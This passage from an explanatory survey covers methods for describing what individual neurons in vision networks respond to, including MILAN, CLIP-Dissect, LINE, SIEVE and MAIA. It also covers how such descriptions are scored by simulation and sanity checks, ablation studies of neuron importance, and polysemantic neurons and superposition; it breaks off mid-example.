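All these programs depend on concepts that somebody chose and labelled beforehand. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes free sentences instead. To train it, the team collected the most activating image regions for about 20,000 neurons in seven vision models and had three people describe what each set had in common. For a new neuron, MILAN takes the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked, and looks for the description d with the highest value of

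log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here E is the set of marked images, p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe these images with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any neuron at all. With λ = 1, this is the pointwise mutual information between the description and the images. The team found that λ = 1 produced clumsy sentences because it penalizes common words such as "the", so they set λ to 0.2.

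The second term discourages vague answers. Suppose a person would write "green areas" with probability 0.02, both for these images and for any other neuron's. "Grass near animals" has a probability of only 0.01 for these images but 0.0001 in general. An ordinary captioning program would choose "green areas". With λ = 0.2, "green areas" scores −3.13 and "grass near animals" scores −2.76, so MILAN chooses the more specific description.

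MILAN uses two trained networks to estimate these probabilities. The first proposes 50 likely descriptions, which the program then ranks by the formula. The team left one network out of the training data and compared the descriptions of its neurons with human ones. On a measure of similarity in meaning, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38, Network Dissection 0.21 to 0.25, and compositional explanations at most 0.03. The last figure is surprising, since formulas fit the active regions better than single labels do. The team attributes it to the larger vocabulary available to its version of Network Dissection. Long chains of ORs also don't read much like sentences, which may have lowered the score of compositional explanations.

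These scores measure agreement with people, so they don't give the share of neurons that MILAN describes correctly. MILAN also makes mistakes that a fixed list would prevent. It called brass instruments noodle dishes, and it mentioned only the dogs when describing a neuron that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes.

CLIP-Dissect, which Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng published in 2023, needs neither labelled photographs nor human descriptions of neurons. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. One turns an image into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a text, and the two lists are similar if the text fits the image. The user supplies unlabelled photographs and a list of words. Zaigrajew and colleagues, for example, ran it with the 20,000 most common English words. The program then

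1. scores every photograph against every word with CLIP;
2. records the neuron's activation for every photograph;
3. picks the word whose scores best match the activations, using a softened form of MILAN's formula that gives more weight to photographs that activate the neuron strongly.

This makes it easy to try a new vocabulary, but the description is still limited to the words in that vocabulary, and any mistake in how CLIP matches words to pictures carries over.

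### A weighted sum of concepts

The words and formulas above describe which images activate a neuron but not how strongly. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), Oikarinen and Weng write the activation as a weighted sum of concepts. A description of this kind might be

a(x) ≈ 2.0 · dog(x) + 1.2 · cat(x) + 0.4 · grass(x)

where each term on the right contains a number between 0 and 1 for how clearly the concept appears in image x. These numbers come from human labels or from a network similar to CLIP, and the program fits the weights to the neuron's recorded activations. For a dog on grass, this sum predicts 2.4, and for a cat indoors 1.2. The formula "dog OR cat" would treat both photographs alike.

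A weighted sum of concepts gives a number for every image, as does the curvature formula that Pospisil and colleagues fitted to AlexNet. In principle, the sum can also include negative weights for concepts that suppress the neuron, such as Leonberger features for the Border Collie neuron. Each added concept improves the fit but makes the sum harder to read.

### Programs that test their own descriptions

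The programs described so far each make one pass over a fixed set of photographs, so they can still mistake a curve detector for a clock detector. A researcher would check by finding or making an image of a clock without curves. MAIA, a 2024 system by Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues, gives this job to an AI agent. The agent is a language model that can also process images. It writes short programs to find the photographs that activate a neuron most, generate new images from text, or edit existing ones. It then reads the activations, revises its hypothesis and designs the next experiment.

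This makes MAIA the most flexible of these methods, but it depends heavily on the model that runs it. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the first run gave no description for about 10 neurons in a ResNet and about 20 in a vision transformer. The freely available models that the team tried failed to write working code and lost track of the images in long prompts. Later that year, Shaham and others presented OpenMAIA, a version for open models.

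LINE, the method of Zaigrajew and colleagues, replaces the free choice of experiments with a fixed loop that a small language model can run. It needs the neuron's activations but no access to weights or gradients. To begin, the program draws up a scoreboard of ten ImageNet classes, five that activate the neuron strongly and five at random. Each round then has four steps:

1. The language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept.
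2. An image generator makes five pictures of it, varying the camera angle and lighting.
3. The network under study processes the pictures, and the program records the neuron's activations.
4. The average activation becomes the concept's score and goes on the scoreboard.

After ten rounds, the language model proposes one more concept to summarize the three best, and the concept with the highest score overall becomes the final description. Zaigrajew and colleagues give the full record for neuron 1255 in the last layer before the classifier of a ResNet-50 trained on scenes. The table shortens the reasons the language model gave.

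| Round | Concept | Score | Reason for proposing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | pool table | 0.88 | ImageNet class |
| Start | dumbbell | 0.72 | ImageNet class |
| Start | barbell | 0.62 | ImageNet class |
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 | Sports equipment |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 | Flat objects with straight edges |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 | Equipment that involves weights |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 | Heavy objects with a long handle |
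| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 | An axis with weights attached |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 | What the weights are made of |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 | Long, straight, heavy objects |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 | Common weightlifting equipment |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 | Long, thin objects with weights |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 | Lifting a long, heavy object |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 | Physical activity with a table |

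The first proposal was already on the scoreboard. The second was based on the shape of the pool table and failed. The third scored far higher than any earlier one, although the reasoning behind it was partly wrong, because weights aren't used on a pool table. The proposals in the remaining rounds were variations on bars and weights, plus repeats of two concepts from the starting list, and none scored higher.

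"Weightlifting" is a better label than "pool table", but it doesn't explain why pool tables activate the neuron more than dumbbells do. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the loop followed one path and neglected the other. The neuron may respond to two unrelated things, or it may respond to a kind of room, since the network classifies scenes and pictures of weightlifting usually show a gym, while a picture of a dumbbell need not. A few more images, such as an empty gym or a person lifting weights on a beach, would help decide which, but the program searches only for higher scores, not for images that would distinguish between explanations.

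On average, the language model supplied the best description for 25 per cent of neurons, and the starting list of ImageNet classes supplied it for the rest. The main evaluation uses INVERT's kind of score, the probability that a generated picture of the concept activates the neuron more than an ordinary photograph does. LINE averaged 0.95 across six networks, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.82 for INVERT. LINE had an advantage because the evaluation used the same image generator that LINE searches with. Its average fell to 0.93 when Zaigrajew and colleagues gave it a different generator, so the shared generator explains only a small part of its lead.

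The revisions help much less with predicting the neuron's activation on ordinary photographs. Across a whole dataset, the correlation between how well a photograph fits the description and how strongly it activates the neuron averaged about 0.05, with or without the revisions.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also did the reverse, editing the described object out of real photographs. Removing the volcano or the steam train brought two neurons' activations close to zero. This is more direct evidence than a high score on generated pictures because the rest of the scene stays roughly the same. However, the editing program sometimes left the object in place or altered something else, so a person had to check the results.

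Ji and colleagues designed their method, SIEVE, to account for the possibility that some neurons may have no clear function and that a plausible label may be wrong. It first drops any neuron whose 99th-percentile activation is too low relative to its median, with a cut-off ratio of ten in the main experiments. For each remaining neuron, it crops the 20 most activating photographs to the active region, groups similar crops and uses CLIP to pick two concepts per group from a list. Finally, it generates pictures of each concept and measures what share of them activate the neuron more strongly than 99 per cent of ordinary photographs do.

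For neuron 162 in a ResNet-18, this procedure produced two plausible concepts. Pictures of a "curly dense coat" passed the test 98 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for pictures of "small round beards". Both concepts came from the same highly activating photographs, so a method without the last step could have reported either. Unlike LINE, SIEVE discards a failed hypothesis instead of revising it.

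Ji and colleagues ran the same test on descriptions from earlier methods, for the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50:

| Method | Output | What it needs | Pictures that pass the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | One label | Photographs with marked concepts | 45% |
| MILAN | A sentence | Human descriptions of other neurons | 46% |
| CLIP-Dissect | One word | CLIP and a word list | 58% |
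| SIEVE | Several concepts | CLIP, a word list and an image generator | 86% |

All four are far above the 1 per cent that ordinary photographs would reach. But the 86 per cent is not comparable with the other figures, because Ji and colleagues discard every hypothesis that scores below the initial average and then average the rest, which is bound to raise the result. Without this step, SIEVE reached 73 per cent. That figure also leaves out the neurons dropped at the start, and Ji and colleagues don't report how many they dropped. SIEVE therefore gives more trustworthy descriptions for the neurons it keeps, but its results don't show what share of a layer's neurons can be described.

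### The same approach in the monkey brain

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, applied a similar procedure to macaque neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and V4, the middle stage that Pospisil and colleagues had compared with AlexNet. A monkey cannot be shown a million photographs, so the team used digital twins, which are neural networks trained to predict how strongly each recorded neuron responds to an image. They kept only the neurons whose responses the twins predicted well, which were 438 in V1 (84 per cent of those recorded) and 205 in V4 (52 per cent).

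For each neuron, Lad and colleagues ran 1.2 million photographs through the twin and picked out the 15 with the strongest predicted response and, for neurons active enough to be suppressed, the 15 with the weakest. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro described every picture in detail, then used the descriptions to hypothesize what each set had in common. The team had it compare descriptions instead of the pictures themselves because current models compare many texts more reliably than many images. They asked for visual detail instead of names, so a description might mention a glossy dark sphere with a bright highlight instead of an eye. An image generator then made new pictures from each hypothesis, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

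In V4, the best new picture drove 96.1 per cent of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural photographs. A program had first shifted, rotated and resized each picture to get the strongest response, because the descriptions often did not specify where a feature should appear. Random photographs adjusted in the same way drove only 8.8 per cent of neurons above that level, so the content of the descriptions matters. The twins covered about half of the recorded V4 neurons, so the method succeeded for roughly 50 per cent of all those recorded, and the neurons without twins remain untested.

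The descriptions worked as well for V1 as for V4 in activating neurons, but not in suppressing them. Pictures based on the descriptions pushed 97.6 per cent of the V4 neurons tested below the 5th percentile, compared with 56.6 per cent in V1. Adjusted random photographs did the same for 23.5 per cent of V1 neurons. Lad and colleagues suggest that words may be too coarse for exact orientations and fine patterns, or that many different images suppress a V1 neuron and one description can't cover them all. For V1, neuroscientists already have formulas for striped patches of a given orientation and width, which are more precise than words.

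The 95th percentile is also a fairly modest goal, since one natural photograph in twenty reaches it and a neuron passes if just one of its pictures does. The procedure runs only once per neuron and never revises a hypothesis, although Lad and colleagues call it a closed loop. They have not yet shown the new pictures to a monkey. The photographs come from ImageNet, and Lad and colleagues caution that the captioning model, the image generator and the network inside the V4 twin all learned from similar pictures. A feature common in such photographs is easy for these models to describe, draw and recognize, which could make a description look more accurate than it is.

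## Testing a description against the neuron's whole behaviour

Most of the scores in the previous section depend on a neuron's strongest responses or on pictures generated to match its description. To stand in for the neuron, a description also has to predict how it responds to all the other photographs. Researchers test this by simulation, predicting the neuron's activations from the description alone and comparing them with the real values.

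### Simulation and the correlation score

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation in 2023 for language models, using GPT-4 both to write the descriptions and to make the predictions. Oikarinen and Weng adapted it to vision in 2024 to test their Linear Explanations, the weighted sums of concepts from the previous section. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside a fifth of the photographs for testing, which is 10,000 for ImageNet.
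2. For each test photograph, have SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP, estimate the probability that each concept in the description is present.
3. Multiply each probability by the concept's weight and add up the results. A description with a single label has one concept with a weight of 1.
4. Calculate the correlation between these predictions and the neuron's real activations.

Oikarinen and Weng first adjusted SigLIP's probabilities to match ImageNet's labels, so that they would be close to what a person would say. They also argue that one model should write the description and another should make the predictions, because a single model could use a word in the same wrong sense both times, giving a bad description a good score.

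Take an invented neuron, five photographs and three possible descriptions:

| Photograph | Real activation | "dog" | "snow" | 2 · snow + 1 · dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in the snow | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Skier | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Snowmobile on a snowy road | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Dog on a sofa | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Beach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation | | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

For "dog", the average activation is 2 and the average prediction is 0.4. Multiplying each photograph's two deviations from these averages and adding the products gives 1.2 − 0.4 + 0 − 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.0. The squared deviations add up to 10 for the activations and 1.2 for the predictions, so the correlation is 1.0 divided by the square root of 10 × 1.2, or 0.29. The top photograph alone isn't enough to choose between "dog" and "snow", but the other four make the difference obvious.

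A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Doubling every prediction leaves the score unchanged, so the score doesn't measure whether the predictions are the right size.

Oikarinen and Weng compared five methods on the second-to-last layers of five networks. Network Dissection and MILAN need activation maps, so they have no scores for the networks whose tested neurons output one number per image.

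| Network | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Linear Explanations (labels) | Linear Explanations (SigLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18, trained on scenes | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| VGG-16, trained on small images | – | – | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Vision transformer, base size | – | – | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Vision transformer, large | – | – | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

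The last two columns differ in whether human labels or SigLIP supplied the concepts. The SigLIP version did best on every network, but on ResNet-50 its predictions account for only about 14 per cent of the variation in activation (0.38 squared). Even if scaled as well as possible, those predictions would have errors about 93 per cent as large as those from guessing the neuron's average every time. MILAN's predictions, at 0.09, account for less than 1 per cent of the variation.

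The test itself may account for part of the SigLIP version's lead. The explaining and predicting models were different, but both were SigLIP models and may represent concepts in similar ways. The label version also used some terms that a simulator handles poorly, such as "leporid", a term for rabbits and hares. The SigLIP version kept its lead when Oikarinen and Weng made the predictions with a model from another family.

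The number of concepts in a description also affects its score. The SigLIP descriptions of ResNet-50 neurons contain 4.7 concepts on average, while most of the competing methods give one label or one sentence. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, an earlier version of *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) limited the SigLIP descriptions to one concept, and their score on ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.24, still above CLIP-Dissect's 0.19. But longer descriptions don't always score well. INVERT's logical formulas scored 0.23, and clustered compositional explanations scored only 0.15 with fifteen concepts per neuron. The clustered method takes its concepts from Broden, which lacks the animal species that matter in the late layers of an ImageNet network.

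The 2026 methods LINE and SIEVE mainly report other scores, which can't be converted into simulation correlations. Even when a paper reports a correlation, it may measure something different. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) simulated neurons in LLaVA, a model that takes images and text and replies in text, but predicted an activation for every patch of an image instead of one for the whole image. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions but could not locate objects precisely enough to make these predictions, so another program outlined the described object. Patches inside the outline counted as 1 and patches outside as 0. The resulting score depends on finding the right part of an image, so it can't be compared directly with the ones in the table.

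### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its top images

One reason for the low scores is that most methods look only at the photographs that activate a neuron most. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a neuron's effect on the network these photographs account for. They set one neuron in ResNet-50 to zero, ran the ImageNet validation photographs through the network with and without it, and calculated the neuron's impact on each photograph x as

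I(x) = ½ · ( ΔAcc(x) − ΔL(x) )

ΔAcc(x) is 1/N if the network classifies x correctly only with the neuron, −1/N if only without it, and 0 otherwise, where N is the number of photographs the complete network classifies correctly. ΔL(x) is how much the neuron changes the loss on x, as a share of the network's total loss. The loss is a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability, so ΔL(x) also reflects changes too small to alter the network's answer.

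They then sorted the photographs by activation. A neuron's top impact for the first 10 per cent is the sum of |I(x)| over those photographs divided by the sum over all of them. If |I(x)| were the same for every photograph, the top impact would be 10 per cent.

| Photographs, most activating first | First layer | Last block | Average over all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 photographs) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
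| Top 0.2% (100) | 0.32% | 2.01% | 1.52% |
| Top 2% (1,000) | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% (5,000) | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% (25,000) | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The 15 photographs that MILAN uses account for about a quarter of one per cent of a neuron's effect, and the 100 that CLIP-Dissect uses account for about 1.5 per cent. Each of those 100 has almost eight times the effect of an average photograph, so there is some reason to start with them, but they are too few to account for much of the total. In the first layer, the effect is spread almost evenly over the photographs.

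These shares depend partly on two choices in the measure. It counts helpful and harmful effects alike, and it replaces the activation with zero, so photographs that already leave the neuron at zero contribute nothing. Replacing the activation with the neuron's average would give those photographs some weight. But changing either choice seems unlikely to turn 1.5 per cent into most of a neuron's effect.

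A description of the images that activate a neuron most strongly may not fit the images that activate it more weakly. Neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Methods that use only the top images describe the snow and miss the dogs. Neuron 140 is more uniform, since it responds to birds throughout, but the kind of bird changes with the strength of the activation.

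### Checking the scores themselves

Researchers have scored descriptions in so many ways that results from different papers are hard to compare. Oikarinen and colleagues present a unified framework, covering 19 earlier studies and 18 scores, in which almost every score is a calculation on two lists. One list holds the neuron's activation for each image, and the other records whether, or how clearly, the described concept appears in it. The second list can come from human labels, crowdworkers, a model, or the prompts given to an image generator.

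Their small example shows how a score can go wrong. A neuron responds to pets, and the test set has two pictures of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of activating pictures that show the concept, and precision is the share of the concept's pictures that activate the neuron.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
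| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The label "animal" has perfect recall although it is too broad, and "dog" and "cat" have perfect precision although they are too narrow. Only IoU ranks "pet" above all three. In the original Network Dissection study, crowdworkers looked at a neuron's top images and judged whether the label fit. This kind of check measures recall or something very close to it, so it can't reveal that a label is too broad.

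Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. The missing labels test takes a correct description and deletes a random half of its concept labels. The extra labels test adds wrong labels at random until there are twice as many. Both changes make the description worse, so a reliable score should fall. The requirement is lenient, because a drop of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 is enough. A score passes if it drops for more than 90 per cent of neurons. They applied both tests to neurons in eight settings, some from language models, and also to ideal neurons that match a concept perfectly. For the real neurons, these were some of the results:

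| Score | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when there are extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fails |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fails |
| INVERT's AUC | 53% | 100% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fails |
| Correlation, half the images from the top | 88% | 60% | Fails |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| Correlation, all images | 99% | 100% | Passes |

Apart from IoU and correlation, only the F1-score, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve passed clearly.

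The failures happen mainly because most concepts are rare. Suppose that 10 photographs out of 10,000 activate a neuron and the description fits exactly those 10. Accuracy, the share of photographs on which description and neuron agree, is 100 per cent. If the description also fits 10 photographs that don't activate the neuron, accuracy drops only to 99.9 per cent, because the 9,980 photographs unrelated to the concept still count as agreements. IoU drops from 1 to 0.5, and the correlation from 1 to 0.71.

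The choice of test inputs can make a high score misleading. Bills and colleagues calculated some of their correlations on a sample in which half the texts were those that activated the neuron most strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this with 25 inputs from the top 0.2 per cent of activations and 25 random ones. Rare errors seldom appear among 25 random inputs, so the correlation behaves more like recall, and overly broad descriptions can score well.

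Generated pictures cause the opposite problem. The prompt guarantees that one concept is present, but nobody has listed what else activates the neuron, so the labels are incomplete. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, tests on such pictures can only use scores that favour overly narrow descriptions. This affects both 2026 methods. Zaigrajew and colleagues report a score of 0.99 for describing neuron 589 in a ResNet-50 trained on scenes as "rapeseed", but generated rapeseed fields would score just as well if the neuron responded to every yellow field. Ji and colleagues' pass rate for SIEVE is a form of precision and has the same weakness. They introduced it because the usual alternative, comparing a description with the correct class name, works only in the final layer.

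Passing the checks is a minimum requirement. In a second test, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier, and measured how reliably each score ranks correct descriptions above wrong ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, while IoU got 0.81 and recall 0.67. Rank correlation, which compares only the order of the images, got 0.09 because the order among thousands of irrelevant images is mostly noise. Cosine similarity did almost as well as correlation, but it depends heavily on a neuron's average activation. Output neurons have unusually clear meanings, so a score that works on them may do less well on neurons in the middle of a network.

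A good score on a sample of images could also be luck, especially if a program has searched thousands of concepts for the best match. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats the search as learning in reverse, where the neuron is fixed and the program looks for the concept that fits it. The paper adapts results from learning theory to limit how far a score on a sample can be from the score on all images. It also replaces the single best label with a set of candidates that has a statistical guarantee of containing the right one. The limits hold for any list of concepts but don't account for how the concepts relate to each other, so they may be looser than necessary.

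### Asking people about all the images

In all these simulations, a model decides what a photograph shows. People could check this, but correlation requires a label for every photograph. With 50,000 photographs, three raters per photograph and 0.4 cents per rating, checking a single description would cost about 600 dollars. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation*, Oikarinen and colleagues reduced this to 72 cents.

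Most of the saving comes from choosing which photographs to show. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 photographs, a random sample of 90 has less than a one in ten chance of including any of them. The program therefore picks photographs more often if they activate the neuron unusually strongly and, by SigLIP's estimate, contain the concept. It then gives these photographs less weight to correct for picking them more often. This technique, called importance sampling, cut the number of ratings needed by a factor of about 30.

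The other saving comes from handling mistakes. The raters, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, were wrong about 13 per cent of the time. Suppose a concept appears in 1 per cent of photographs and two raters both report seeing it. If it is there, the chance of this is 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.76, and if it isn't, the chance is 0.13 × 0.13 = 0.017. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the concept is present is

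0.76 × 0.01 / (0.76 × 0.01 + 0.017 × 0.99) ≈ 0.31

A majority vote would have recorded a definite yes. Replacing the flat 1 per cent with SigLIP's estimate for each photograph reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of five.

The study tested 100 random neurons in each of two networks, with one description per neuron from each of five methods. One of the methods, Describe-and-Dissect, has a language model write a description from the top images. The table sets the results from people, calculated with the flat 1 per cent, beside the simulation scores:

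| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-50, people | Vision transformer, SigLIP | Vision transformer, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| INVERT, one concept | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| MAIA | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the order of the methods stayed the same and that the SigLIP scores are therefore reliable. The top method did stay the same, as did the whole order on the vision transformer. But on ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect moved from fourth place to second, although its lead over CLIP-Dissect is smaller than the margin of error. The study also reports results that use SigLIP's estimates for the Bayesian step, which agree better with the simulation but are a weaker check because SigLIP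 contributes to both sides of the comparison.

The two systems that rely most on large language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, did no better than much simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think that these two systems describe the top images too specifically and that the quality of their descriptions varies more from neuron to neuron. They expect such systems to do better on sparse autoencoder features, which tend to have a single meaning.

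People's labels gave lower correlations than SigLIP's for four of the five methods on ResNet-50 and for all five on the transformer. Errors by the raters may explain some of this. Even the best human-rated score, 0.18, corresponds to about 3 per cent of the variation. The study didn't include the longer descriptions that scored 0.38, so no one has checked that figure with human raters. Oikarinen and Weng worked on Linear Explanations, the sanity checks that favour correlation, and the study in which their method won. Linear Explanations minimize the squared error over all photographs, which is close to maximizing the correlation. Scoring by correlation therefore gives their method an advantage over methods designed for the top images, though the case for correlation doesn't depend on who made it.

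### Whether the neuron matters to the network

A description could predict a neuron's activation perfectly even if the network hardly needs that neuron. Researchers usually test how much the network needs a neuron by ablation. They fix the neuron's activation at zero, or at its average, for every image and measure how much worse the network performs. For a channel, they fix the whole activation map.

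Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation at DeepMind to ask whether easily interpreted neurons matter more than others. They tested a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They set activations to zero, having found that using the average did more damage. To measure how selective a neuron is, they took its average activation for the class that activates it most, μ_max, and its average for all other classes, μ_rest:

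selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A neuron whose activation averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, and one that is active only for cats has a selectivity of 1.

Selective neurons were no more important than unselective ones. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was only 0.095. In the 11-layer network it was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less, though this came almost entirely from the early layers. Morcos and Barrett (2018) summed this up for the general public in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, saying that "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing ones.

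That summary is broader than the experiment, which measured only selectivity for classes. A neuron can be easy to interpret without being selective for a class. Curve detectors have low class selectivity, since curves appear in pictures of almost everything, yet they are among the best-understood neurons in any vision network. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features and that their result may not apply to it.

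In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) changed neurons' class selectivity by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalized it. In a ResNet-20 trained on small photographs, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and when they brought it almost to zero, the network lost about 2 per cent. Increasing selectivity made every network worse. Networks can therefore work largely without class-selective neurons, but this doesn't show whether an ordinary network uses the ones it has.

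Finding that out meant looking at individual classes instead of overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a neuron that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scenes. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. With 365 classes, some large drops would occur by chance, but chance wouldn't explain why the damaged classes match what the neuron responds to. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing selective neurons does less damage to overall accuracy, but found that it does more damage to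 the worst-affected class, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of neurons from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same scenes. They ranked the layer's 512 neurons by how much the removal of each one hurt the recognition of a class. For ski resorts, the top four respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50 per cent, changed as follows:

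| Neurons removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern was similar for the other classes. Removing the 20 most important neurons for a class brought its accuracy down to 53.0 per cent on average, and keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues also found that the neurons that best match a concept are important to many classes, which is the reverse of what the "cat neuron" summary suggests. However, they measured interpretability by how well a neuron matched things like snow and trees, not by how selective it was for one of the network's own classes.

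Redundancy makes all of these results harder to interpret. Suppose two neurons respond to snow and each adds 3 to the score for "ski resort", while the strongest competing class has a score of 2. Removing either neuron leaves 3 against 2, so the answer stays the same, but removing both changes it. Both neurons therefore look useless when tested one at a time, although the network depends on the pair. Real networks contain such overlaps. In the VGG-16, several neurons match "airplane" and several match "head". If removing a selective neuron does no harm, as in the DeepMind experiments, other neurons may be doing the same job.

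Bau and colleagues' ranking could miss neurons for the same reason, because they tested neurons one at a time. It can't have missed many for ski resorts, since the network did little better than guessing with only the remaining 492 neurons. But those neurons may still carry information that later layers could use only after retraining, which Bau and colleagues didn't do. Zhou and colleagues partly avoided the problem with testing neurons individually by removing them in sequence, each time choosing the neuron whose removal most reduced accuracy on a class, given those already removed. Removing five neurons this way lowered accuracy on a class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random neurons made almost no difference.

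Overall accuracy is a weak test of a replacement for a neuron. Deleting the bed neuron lowered the network's accuracy by only 0.2 points, so a replacement that always output zero would lose no more than that. An accurate replacement has to do better than constant zero on bedrooms and youth hostels, where the network's output depends on the neuron.

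## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

To replace a neuron, a description has to cover everything that activates the neuron. This is hardest for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers now think the neuron is the wrong unit to describe in such cases, and look for patterns of activation across a whole layer instead.

### Two roles or one broad concept

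A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to unrelated concepts, not just to a wide range of pictures. Neuron 140 in ResNet-50, from the previous section, responds to many kinds of bird, but "bird" is a single concept. Neuron 136 responds to two unrelated concepts, with high activations for snow and skiing and lower ones for dog-like animals. When Oikarinen and Weng divided its activations into eight equal ranges, the high ranges contained far fewer photographs, so a method that uses only the top images may be describing the less common of the neuron's two roles.

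It isn't always obvious whether two things are unrelated. Dogs and snow appear together in pictures of dog sleds, so neuron 136 could arguably be detecting a single theme. Dogs on sofas would be a good test. If they activate the neuron as much as dogs in the snow do, it probably isn't detecting that theme. People can also miss a real connection, as with "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which looked like a random list until Mu and Andreas noticed the vertical rails. Calling a neuron polysemantic therefore always means that nobody has yet found what the things it responds to have in common.

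A polysemantic neuron gives later layers an ambiguous signal. A moderate activation of neuron 136 could come from a dog or from a little snow, and the network still has to classify the photograph correctly.

### Storing three features in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, a hypothesis that Nelson Elhage and colleagues explored in 2022 using small artificial networks. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons by storing each feature as a pattern over several neurons and letting the patterns overlap.

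Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three features: dog as (1, 0), snow as (0, 1) and car as (0.7, 0.7). The first number is the activation of neuron 1 and the second that of neuron 2. If a photograph contains two features, their patterns add up. In the next layer, a neuron that is supposed to detect cars calculates

ReLU( 0.7 · neuron 1 + 0.7 · neuron 2 − 0.7 )

| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Car detector |
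|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog, partly hidden | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Snow | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Dog in the snow | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

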